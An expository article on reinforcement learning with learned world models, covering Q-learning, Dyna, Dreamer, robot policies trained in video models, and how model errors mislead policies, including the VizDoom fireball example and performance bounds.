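# Neural networks that generate training data for other networks: guidance, exploration and biased data

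## What it means for one network to train another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights so that the function does better on some data. People usually collect the data, such as photographs with captions, text from the web, or recordings of a robot at work. In some systems, a second network produces some or all of the data. The second network might predict what would happen if a robot turned left, so that the first can train on the prediction as if the robot had made the turn. Or it might write mathematics problems for the first to attempt. The *learner* is the network whose performance the designers want to improve, and the *generator* is the network that produces the learner's data, tasks or behaviour.

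*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) presents AI research as moving from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from". It describes two nested loops, an inner one that trains on existing data and an outer one that looks for more. A generator does some of the outer loop's work. It is also a trained network with its own errors, and the learner trains on those errors too.

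### Reinforcement learning in a small maze

Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards rather than worked answers. Sutton's 1990 paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a maze that has all the necessary parts. The maze is a grid of 6 by 9 cells with a start, a goal and some barrier cells. The *agent*, the thing that acts, occupies one cell at a time, and that cell is the *state*. Its four *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. A move into a barrier or off the edge leaves it where it was. Entering the goal brings a *reward* of 1 and sends the agent back to the start for another trial, or *episode*. Every other move brings a reward of 0. The agent has no map and learns the layout only by moving.

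A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In the maze a list with one move per cell would do; in larger problems the policy is usually a neural network. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole course of action, and that number is the *return*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the discounted sum of future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

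The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a route that reaches the goal on its 14th move has a return of 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, while one that reaches it on its 100th move has a return of about 0.006. Without discounting, both returns would be 1, so maximizing the return would not favor the shorter route.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with correct action values for the best policy would need nothing else, since it could simply pick the action with the highest value in each cell. In practice it has to estimate them. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one estimate after every move. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the rule is

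Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The old estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

If every value starts at zero and α is 0.1, the rule changes nothing until the agent reaches the goal by chance. The first arrival raises only the final move's value, from 0 to 0.1, as Rawat (2026) points out in a study of a similar maze in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The next time the agent takes that route, the value of the move before the final one rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. The effect of the reward spreads back towards the start by about one cell per trial. The rule uses only s, a, r and s′, and the arithmetic is the same wherever they came from.

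### Exploration and rare rewards

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value never finds out whether its low estimates are wrong. *Exploration* means trying actions for the information they may provide as well as for their expected reward. In the most common method, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem on which random exploration fails badly. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid of N by N cells. Each move takes it one row down and one column to the left or right, so an episode lasts N moves. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure with reward 1 or a bomb with reward −1, and the agent opens it only by moving right every time. An agent that moves at random does this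 with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ episodes on average. That is about a million episodes for N = 20 and more than a quadrillion for N = 50. Yet the grid has only N² cells, and an agent that goes right whenever it has learned which action does so will open the chest within N episodes.

Each step to the right also incurs a penalty of 0.01/N, so the agent at first receives only small penalties on the correct route. If it follows its current estimates, it turns away from the chest.

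*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with a simple chain of states, each with one correct action. A wrong action ends the episode, and only the last state carries a reward. Random exploration again needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The paper compares the chain to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for the same problem. Jiang and colleagues describe another obstacle besides rare, or *sparse*, rewards. Because an agent trains on its own experience, a passable strategy tends to reinforce itself and keep the agent from finding a better one.

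### Models of the environment and the two proposals of 1990

Q-learning is *model-free*: it estimates how good each move is without representing what the move does. A *model-based* method also learns to predict the consequences. A trained network that makes these predictions is usually called a *world model*. It takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back in produces an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that never took place in the real environment. For the maze, a world model could be a table with four entries per cell. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes world models at the other extreme, which learn to predict from images and video, often at the scale of the internet.

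In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* proposed a way to improve a policy with a learned model. It used two recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them and so preserves a trace of earlier inputs. The *controller* produces actions, and the model network learns to predict the controller's next inputs, including special units that register pain and pleasure. Because the model is differentiable, one can calculate backwards through it how a small change in each controller weight would alter the predicted pain, and then change the weights to reduce it. Schmidhuber (1991) defined the two parts in general terms. A controller receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that change the environment's state, and a world model predicts future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

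Sutton (1990) made the other proposal, Dyna, in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent learns a world model while it acts, and applies the same learning rule to real moves and to hypothetical moves drawn from the model. All of Sutton's experiments used tables, but he treated this as a limit of the experiments rather than of the idea.

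In Dyna, the model supplies the policy with imagined experience, while in Schmidhuber's version it supplies a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the weights. Rawat remarks that the two papers do not cite each other, and credits Schmidhuber with the first proposal to improve a policy by passing gradients through a learned model. That credit may be too generous, because Schmidhuber refers to earlier model networks by Paul Werbos and Michael Jordan, and Sutton also names Werbos as a forerunner.

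Schmidhuber's two networks can also swap roles. In one sentence, the 1990 paper suggests giving the controller extra reward wherever the model's predictions are wrong. The controller then becomes the generator, because its actions produce the model's training data. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) presents this contest as the general form of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data such as images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

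### Random error and bias

A world model can be wrong in two ways, and the difference matters for whatever trains on it. Suppose one cell of the maze has a slippery floor, so a move to the right fails one time in five. In 25 tries the agent should see about five failures, but it may well see seven and estimate the failure rate at 0.28 instead of 0.20. This is *random error*, and its typical size falls with the square root of the number of tries, from 0.08 after 25 tries to 0.008 after 2,500.

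*Bias* is systematic error, which does not average out with more data from the same source. The simplest Dyna model that Rawat describes is a table that stores only the most recent outcome of each move. On the slippery cell, it predicts either certain success or certain failure, even after a million tries, because it cannot store a probability.

For the learner, a generator can turn the first kind of error into the second. If a world model learns a failure rate of 0.28, every imagined rollout uses that rate. A learner that trains on a million of these rollouts will estimate the rate very precisely, but as 0.28. Only more tries on the real floor can bring the estimate closer to 0.20.

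However, real experience does not always correct the model. Rawat uses economic theory to describe an agent whose possible models all exclude the truth. The agent settles on the model that best fits the data its own policy produces. It may then keep a poor policy, because that data never contradicts the model, however much the agent collects. Schmidhuber described a related problem in 1990, called deadlock, in which the controller repeats one action because an imperfect model favours it, so the model never receives data about the alternatives. In this case the model could represent the truth but lacks the experience to learn it.

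### Five things a generator can supply

Imagined experience is the most literal case of one network training another. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside an environment generated by its own world model, then transferred the policy to the actual environment, the shooting game VizDoom. Until that transfer, the only information from the real game came from the recorded play on which the world model had trained.

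A generator can also supply experiments, which are actions it chooses for what their outcomes will teach a predictor. In Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, the controller outputs the weights of a small network, which steers an agent through a field of forces for some number of steps and ends with a yes or a no. A model estimates the probability of a yes before the run begins and afterwards trains on the stored results. The model is the learner here, and the outside information is the outcome, which neither network decides alone. The paper also includes thought experiments, which involve no environment and get their answer from running the computation.

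The third kind of material is behaviour. A *guide policy* is a second policy that acts for the learner, or advises it, during training. In the maze, it might move the agent to within a few cells of the goal and then let the learner take over, since even random moves have a fair chance of success from there. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) describes an early relative, in which an "experience network" proposes a plan and gradient descent through a chain of world models then improves it. The two are only loosely related, because the experience network directly helps the plan rather than a second network. In both cases, the real environment still determines the rewards when the agent carries out the actions.

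Tasks are different again because they come without answers. PowerPlay, a 2011 framework that Herrmann and colleagues summarise, searches for the simplest problem that the current policy cannot yet solve but can quickly learn to solve, without forgetting how to solve the earlier ones. Later systems replace the search procedure with a network, the *proposer*, and the learner that attempts its tasks is the *solver*. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer, questioner or Alice. PowerPlay defines a problem as a procedure that takes a candidate solution and decides whether it is correct. Such a procedure can serve as a *verifier*, which checks answers independently of the two networks, for example by running a program against tests or compiling a formal proof.

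Finally, a generator can supply labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the outputs that the learner should produce. Distillation, which goes back at least to 1991, uses such examples. A trained network might assign an unlabelled photograph a probability of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for everything else, and a second network is then trained to give the same three numbers for that photograph. The real data here are the photographs and the examples from which the first network learned its labels. If the generator also produces the inputs, the learner's only connection to real data is the generator's past training, unless someone mixes in fresh real examples or checks the labels by other means.

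## Training a policy on experience imagined by a learned model

Sutton's Dyna is still the simplest way to train a policy on imagined experience. Its best-known form, Dyna-Q, applies Q-learning to both real and imagined moves.

### Dyna-Q in a corridor

One round of Dyna-Q has four steps.

1. In state s the agent takes an action a, usually the one with the highest estimated value, and receives a reward r and a new state s′.
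2. It applies the Q-learning rule to this real transition.
3. It updates the world model. If the model is a table, it writes r and s′ into the entry for s and a.
4. It picks a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, reads the predicted reward and next state from the model, and applies the Q-learning rule to this imagined transition. It does this n times before it moves again.

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) write this loop in a general form that covers many other methods. The agent is model-free if it uses no imagined experience (n = 0), and it learns from imagined experience alone if the update on real experience (step 2) is removed.

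In a simple example, an agent can only move right along a corridor of eleven cells. The tenth move reaches the end and brings a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The correct value of the first move is therefore 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Each move always has the same result, so the step size α can be 1, which means each update replaces the old estimate completely.

With one-step Q-learning, the reward spreads back one cell per episode, as in the maze. The last move gets the value 1 in the first episode, the ninth gets 0.9 in the second, and the eighth gets 0.81 in the third. The first move gets its value only at the start of the tenth episode, on the 91st real move.

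After the first episode, a Dyna-Q agent's model contains all ten transitions. Nine imagined updates, made in order from the ninth move back to the first, would give the first move its correct value before the agent takes another step. Dyna-Q picks imagined transitions at random, so it usually needs more. It takes ten draws on average to get each of the nine transitions in turn, or about 90 updates in total. If the agent makes n = 10 imagined updates per real move, it makes 90 in nine real moves, so the first move gets its correct value during the second episode instead of the tenth.

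The table contains only what the agent observed in the first episode, but Dyna-Q can use each observation more than once. Q-learning used the third move once, when the value of the cell it leads to was still 0, and then discarded it, whereas Dyna-Q can use that transition again after the value has changed. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this *planning*, which they define as extra computation that improves predictions or behavior without new data. But a plain list of the ten transitions would have worked just as well as this model.

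### Replaying stored data or sampling from a model

An agent that uses *experience replay* stores its real transitions in such a list, called a buffer, and trains on them repeatedly. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that this is hard to improve on. If a model reproduces every stored transition perfectly, and the agent uses it only to imagine moves from states it has visited, the updates are the same as those from replay. A model with errors should do no better, and it needs more computation.

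Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the argument on 26 Atari games. They compared their method with SimPLe, an earlier one that trained its policy only on experience from a learned model. SimPLe had played reasonably well after about 102,400 real interactions per game, or two hours of play, using 15.2 million imagined transitions. The researchers took Rainbow DQN, a replay-based form of Q-learning, and adjusted a few settings for small amounts of data, so that it started training sooner and trained more often. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000 interactions, with 3.2 million replayed transitions, it was roughly 25% ahead and scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. Rainbow DQN had done badly on so little data with its original settings, so SimPLe's earlier advantage had come largely from those settings.

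Imagined transitions can also make learning unstable. In an extreme version of a two-state example from van Hasselt and colleagues, a single weight w gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. All rewards are 0, so w should be 0. If every imagined move starts in the first state and ends in the second, and the discount factor is 0.99, each update moves w towards 1.98w, which is further from 0. With a step size of 0.1, a hundred updates multiply w by more than 11,000. A buffer of complete episodes would also contain the moves that leave the second state, and updates from those would pull w back. The instability can occur even when the model is accurate, because the agent starts its imagined moves from a different mix of states than its policy would visit.

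One remedy for errors in the model is to imagine backwards. The agent takes a real state, and the model predicts which state and action might have led there. If the predicted state is nonsense, the faulty update applies to a state that the agent will probably never meet. In a small maze of four rooms, the agent learned faster this way than by imagining forwards.

The argument for replay assumes that the model adds nothing to the transitions it has stored. A neural network usually does add something, because it also predicts the outcomes of untried moves. However, a network that estimates action values generalizes too, so it is not obvious why a model should help. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives a theorem that compares the two. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and knows that its environment belongs to some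 set of deterministic environments. It can discard every environment that contradicts its data, then work out the best action values in those that remain. Or it can work with action values directly, and discard only those that violate the Q-learning equation on some observed transition. The first method never leaves more candidate action values than the second, and it sometimes leaves fewer. If the set includes every possible table of transitions, both methods leave the same candidates. This is the case in the corridor, so the model has no advantage over replay there.

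Young and colleagues then tried neural networks on three-by-three mazes. Every agent trained on all possible moves in mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from mazes with two walls, and was tested on the two-wall mazes. One agent learned action values directly from the data. The other two learned them from imagined rollouts that started in states from the data, with one agent using one-step rollouts and the other ten-step rollouts. An agent failed if it chose the wrong move in the same cell in most of its 30 training runs.

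| Data from the two-wall mazes | No model | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only moves along the route to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest cell | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

The models could fill the gaps because the effect of a move depends only on where the agent is and whether there is a wall in the cell it tries to enter, which can be learned from one-wall mazes. The value of a move, however, depends on the whole maze, so the values the first agent had learned in one-wall mazes misled it in the others. The extra information therefore came from an assumption, unintentionally built into the network, that what holds in one maze holds in the next.

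An engineer can also state the assumption explicitly, by restricting the form of the model. In *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics*, Abdelsalam, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025) trained a controller for a laboratory rig with two rotors that behaves somewhat like a helicopter. They required the model to be a short equation built from terms such as sines, cosines and powers. Ten seconds of data, or 1,000 points, were enough to fit it. The controller trained on both real and simulated experience, and it tracked its targets more accurately than one trained on real experience alone.

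Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found that imagined data improved a model-free method on one set of simulated robot tasks but made it worse on most tasks in another, although both sets use the same physics engine. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced the failures to how a method called MBPO trains its model. With this training repaired, MBPO beat the model-free method on five of seven tasks where it had failed. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) started rollouts from random generated states and deliberately distorted the rollouts. In games with varied levels, when little real experience was available, policies trained this way could generalize better than those trained on ordinary rollouts or on the stored data.

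Whether generated data works better than stored data also depends on how much data is stored. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) trained a simulated robot on ten tasks in sequence, refreshing the earlier ones with either stored demonstrations or generated rollouts. When the buffer held one episode, success on three tasks fell to between 22% and 42% with stored data, but stayed above 50% on every task with generated data. With 20 episodes or more, success stayed above 80% on every task with stored data, and generated data did worse on a few early tasks. A generator can be a compact way to keep what earlier data contained, but it seems to be a poor substitute for the data when there is room to store them.

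### Dreamer

In the maze, a state is a cell number. A camera image has thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to the task, and predicting them all at every imagined step is slow. The Dreamer agents instead compress each image into a much smaller state and predict only the sequence of these states.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer 3. In its world model, an encoder turns each image into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. The model predicts the next code from this memory. It uses the memory and code together to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the original image. Predicting the image forces the memory and code to retain information about what the camera saw.

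The training objective also favors states that are easy to predict. Taken too far, this could produce a code that never changes, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Dreamer 3 therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder's codes ten times more strongly than it trains the encoder to make them predictable. It also stops penalizing the mismatch between predicted and actual codes once that mismatch falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

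Two further networks learn from the imagined states. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the return that the actor can expect. A rollout starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and so on up to a horizon of 16 steps, without producing any images. The critic then trains towards a target R, which the agent calculates backwards from the end of the rollout:

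R = r + γ[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

Here r is the predicted reward, v′ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and R′ is the target already calculated for that state. If λ is 0, the target uses only one step of the rollout, as in Q-learning. If λ is 1, it adds up all the predicted rewards in the rollout and uses the critic only for what comes afterwards. Values in between mix the two. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions whose target was higher than the critic's estimate, and it receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

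Sixteen steps is short for many tasks. In the video game Minecraft, experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. The critic has to estimate the rewards that come after a rollout ends, much as the table of values did in the corridor. When it learns that a state is valuable, it uses that value to update its estimate for the starting state of every rollout that ends there. The critic also trains, with a lower weight, on real rewards from the stored experience, so its estimates do not depend only on the model's predictions.

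Dreamer 3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and mazes, and outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for each kind of task. It was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Hafner and colleagues write that it does so reliably, whereas *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes it as solving the diamond task only occasionally. Both can be true because Hafner and colleagues counted the share of trained agents that ever found a diamond, not the share of episodes in which an agent found one. A more recent variant, in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), learns its compact state by predicting the encoder's next output instead of reconstructing the image.

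Dreamer 3 collects new experience from the real game as it trains, which can correct errors in its model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play and did not interact with the game until its final test. This setup is closer to that of a robot that could damage something while it learns.

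Dreamer 4's world model is a transformer with about two billion weights, including the part that compresses the images. It generates each compressed frame by starting from noise and removing it in four passes, where a typical model of this kind needs 64 or more. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the recorded videos, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. The policy practices inside the model only in the last phase, in rollouts that begin from recorded situations, while the world model's weights stay fixed.

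Dreamer 4's design limits bias in two ways. First, the world model and the policy learn from different selections of data. Half the policy's training data comes from sequences in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. A world model trained on the same selection would learn that attempts usually succeed, so Hafner and colleagues used only sequences drawn evenly from the recordings to train its predictions of the game. Second, a penalty during imagined practice keeps the policy close to the behavior it learned by imitation, where the world model's predictions are based on the most data.

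Across 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model with far more general training, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and found no diamonds. Compared with Dreamer 4's own policy before imagined practice, the policy after practice succeeded more often and obtained each item faster, with larger improvements for harder items.

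To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. The model could use only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the inventory sometimes changed by themselves. It needed few recorded actions for training. On one measure, keyboard and mouse data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours gave 85% of the prediction accuracy gained from having all the actions, and on another measure it gave 100%.

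Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, which is no longer impressive as Minecraft play. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four general-purpose coding agents finished the game with little more than a one-paragraph objective. However, they played through a standard code library with built-in pathfinding, while Dreamer 4 had to learn the game from recordings and play it from the pixels on the screen with mouse and keyboard.

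### Robot policies trained in video models

By 2026 several groups had applied this approach to *vision-language-action models*, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Such a policy usually learns by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, but needs many attempts, which are slow and expensive on a real robot. So the policy practices inside a video model that predicts what the cameras would show. The policy can learn to exploit the video model's mistakes, and most of the design work goes into preventing that.

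*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier system called WoVR. It takes a pretrained video generator with five billion weights and trains it further on recordings of the robot. For each planned movement, it draws the gripper's intended position into every camera view as a colored circle, so the generator receives both the command and the scene as images. The circle's size shows the distance, and its color shows how far the gripper is open. The generator also keeps the first real frame as a permanent reference, because recent frames are its own output and may have drifted.

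The policy makes several imagined attempts from the same starting point, and a separate network classifies each as a success or failure. Training then makes the movements from successful attempts more likely. This only works if the attempts differ, which normally means adding independent random noise to each movement. That noise makes the robot arm jitter, and the video model predicts jittery motion poorly. Zhou and colleagues instead apply the same random shift to every movement in a sequence. On a task of adjusting a bottle from random starting positions, the success rate after 50 updates was 92% with the shared shift and 74% with independent noise.

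The first tests of the method used RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator, as a stand-in for the real world. The table gives success rates from random starting positions. Training started from the same imitation policy in every case.

| Further training | Adjust bottle | Click bell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 73% |
| In the simulator, with the same budget of interactions | 69% | 79% |
| In WoVR's video model | 83% | 91% |
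| In WoVR+'s video model | 92% | 94% |
| In the simulator, with no limit | 95% | 99% |

Training on imagined experience worked far better than training directly on the same small amount of real experience, and slightly worse than unlimited direct training. As in the corridor example, the benefit is that the policy needs less real experience.

On real robots, Zhou and colleagues trained one policy for six tasks, from 100 demonstrations of each. They ran it 120 times per task to collect data for the video model, then let the policy practice inside that model without further use of the robots. Average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8% (from 47 to 67 successes in 120 trials). Success rates inside the video model were also strongly correlated with those on the robot, with a correlation of 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy.

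Long tasks were harder. Packing a phone into its box takes about 700 steps in four stages, and the imitation policy succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. When imagined attempts started at the beginning of the task, few reached the last stage. In those that did, objects drifted or disappeared over the long stretch of generated video, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages would succeed. Zhou and colleagues therefore started attempts from recorded states at the beginning of each stage and gave a separate reward for completing that stage.

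The policy packed the phone in 75% of attempts when it had practiced all four stages equally often, and in 20% when it had practiced each stage only as often as a policy would naturally reach it, with the same video model and rewards. Starting every practice attempt at the beginning gave 50%, or 55% with rewards for each stage. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the typical random error can be 11 percentage points. The difference between 50% and 55% may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 20% and 75% is too large for chance to explain.

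Other systems control the error differently. As Zhou and colleagues summarize it, WoVR collects a few new real attempts after the policy changes and trains the video model on them. World-VLA-Loop alternates between improving the policy and refining the model. VLA-MBPO runs short rollouts that start from recorded states.

### Imagined futures as advice

In Dyna, Dreamer and WoVR+, the learner adjusts its estimates or its behavior in response to imagined outcomes as if they had happened. A learner can also receive the predicted future as an extra input, alongside its observations, and train on real rewards. If the predictions are useless, training can reduce the weight on that input until it has no effect.

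Schmidhuber proposed a general version in *On Learning to Think* (2015). The controller can send signals into the world model and read the activity they produce, and it learns from reward which signals are useful. It need not simulate the future step by step, and it can learn to ignore the model. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) built a more specific design, imagination-augmented agents, in which the model predicts a rollout for each possible action. A second network condenses each rollout into a few numbers, and the policy receives these along with the output of an ordinary model-free network. On a box-pushing puzzle, the agent still did well with a deliberately poor model, while a search method that treated the same model as accurate did badly.

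Van Hasselt and colleagues see a similar advantage in using a model to choose the next real action. Suppose the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist. An agent that trains on imagined moves will raise its value estimates for every state along the way, whereas an agent that only plans with the model will walk to the supposed shortcut, fail to get through, and so collect the data the model lacked.

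*Imagine-RL* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a critic predictions from a world model. The robots plug in connectors and press buttons, tasks in which two movements may look equally good to a camera but only one will succeed. For each candidate movement, the world model predicts a third of a second of compact visual features and joint torques. The critic scores the movement from the current image and these predictions. It then trains a small network that steers the large robot policy, while the policy and the world model stay fixed.

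The critic discounts the advice according to how good it has recently been. The system compares what the world model predicted for the last half second with what then happened, and computes a relative error ρ. It multiplies the raw attention weight of each corresponding future prediction by

α = max(0.05, e^(−ρ))

A relative error of 0.1 leaves about 90% of the weight, an error of 1 leaves 37%, and an error of about 3 or more leaves the minimum of 5%.

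Over four tasks with 50 trials each, Imagine-RL's average success rate was 23.6% higher than that of a similar method without a world model, and 60% higher than that of the imitation policies. These are relative gains, so a 23.6% gain would raise a success rate of 50% to about 62%. Some of the gain may come from the measured torques, which the critic receives along with the predicted ones. The discount depends on errors in the preceding half second, so the weight can stay high just before the robot first touches something, when the prediction is most likely to be wrong.

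## How errors in a learned model mislead the policy trained on it

A policy that trains on imagined rollouts learns whatever earns a high reward in the world model. Some of that reward may come from the model's mistakes, and a policy that relies on them scores well in the model but fails in the real environment. This is called *model exploitation*. A faulty model can also mislead a policy that doesn't exploit its mistakes, for example by making every action look worthless.

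### The game without fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent for the shooting game VizDoom that found an error in its learned model of the game. Monsters across the room throw fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained the controller, which had only 1,088 weights, entirely in the game as simulated by this second network. An evolutionary algorithm tried many variants of the controller and favored those that survived longest.

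In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The model had trained only on random play, so deliberate, unusual movements could lead to situations its training data didn't cover. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the internal state of the game engine.

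A search for the best policy tends to find errors even without that access. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 0, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a typical size of 1. The estimates average about 0, but the highest will be about 2.5, or about 3.9 with 10,000 policies. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest produces a bias that grows with the number of policies compared.

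Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. Their model predicts a probability distribution for the next state and samples from it. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the samples are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
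|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model is almost deterministic. Its distribution includes an outcome in which a monster shoots, but that outcome is never sampled, so no fireballs appear whatever the agent does. Nearly every controller then gets a nearly perfect score, so training cannot select the better ones. The trained controller did slightly worse than random play in the real game, but the 17-step gap could be chance because scores varied a lot between games.

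At higher temperatures the fireballs move less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that needs a precise response from the model no longer works reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the model's game was so hard that the controller learned less, though it also took fewer risks.

Choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have led to 0.10, the worst of the five in the real game. Only real games showed that 1.15 was the best.

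### A limit on the damage

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) calculated how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in the model. The limit depends on two distances between probability distributions, both measured by *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. If a floor is slippery 20% of the time and the model predicts 28%, the total variation is 0.08.

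The *model error* ε_m is the distance between what the model predicts and what really happens next, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The *policy shift* ε_π is the distance between the actions of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data, in the state where the two differ most. If no reward is larger than r_max, then

real return ≥ return in the model − [2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)]

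A policy that improves in the model by more than the penalty in square brackets must also improve in the real environment.

The penalty can be so large that the guarantee is useless. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. With a model error of just 0.01 and no policy shift, the penalty is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.01², or 198, which is more than any policy could improve its return.

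The penalty is so large because errors accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, the probability that an imagined rollout has diverged from the real one by step t is at most 0.01t. Summing this bound over all future steps, with discounting, produces the square in the denominator. But after 100 steps the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible probability. If the model error is at most 0.01 in every state, the bound can be replaced with 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Because these rewards are also never negative, this reduces the penalty to about 50.

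Half of the highest possible return is a large loss to result from a model that is 99% accurate at each step. The calculation assumes that after the real and imagined rollouts diverge, the real one receives no reward and the imagined one receives the maximum. Many real errors are far less serious. For example, a robot can usually still pick up a cup when its hand is a millimeter from the predicted position.

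### How long an imagined rollout should be

Most of the penalty comes from following the model for many steps. Janner and colleagues therefore considered *branched rollouts*, which start from a state in the agent's stored real experience and follow the current policy in the model for only k steps. An imagined move in Dyna is a branched rollout with k = 1.

The best length depends on two sources of error. In a short rollout, the policy trains mostly on situations that an older policy got into, which may not be the ones it would get into itself. In a long rollout, the model's mistakes accumulate. If ε′ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, the penalty becomes

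2 r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε′/(1 − γ)]

The first two terms add up to γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ)². One more step reduces that sum by γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ) and increases the last term by ε′/(1 − γ). An extra step therefore lowers the penalty as long as

γᵏ ε_π > ε′

With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.08, extending a model rollout beyond k steps helps only if 0.99ᵏ is greater than 0.8. This is true up to k = 22, so the best rollout length is 23 steps. If the model error were 0.01, the best length would be 230 steps. If it were 0.1 or more, the agent should not use the model at all.

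With a maximum reward of 1, returns cannot exceed 100, but the penalty is about 1,955 at 23 imagined steps and 2,000 at none, so these numbers, like the earlier ones, guarantee nothing. The formula is useful only for showing whether to use more or fewer imagined steps.

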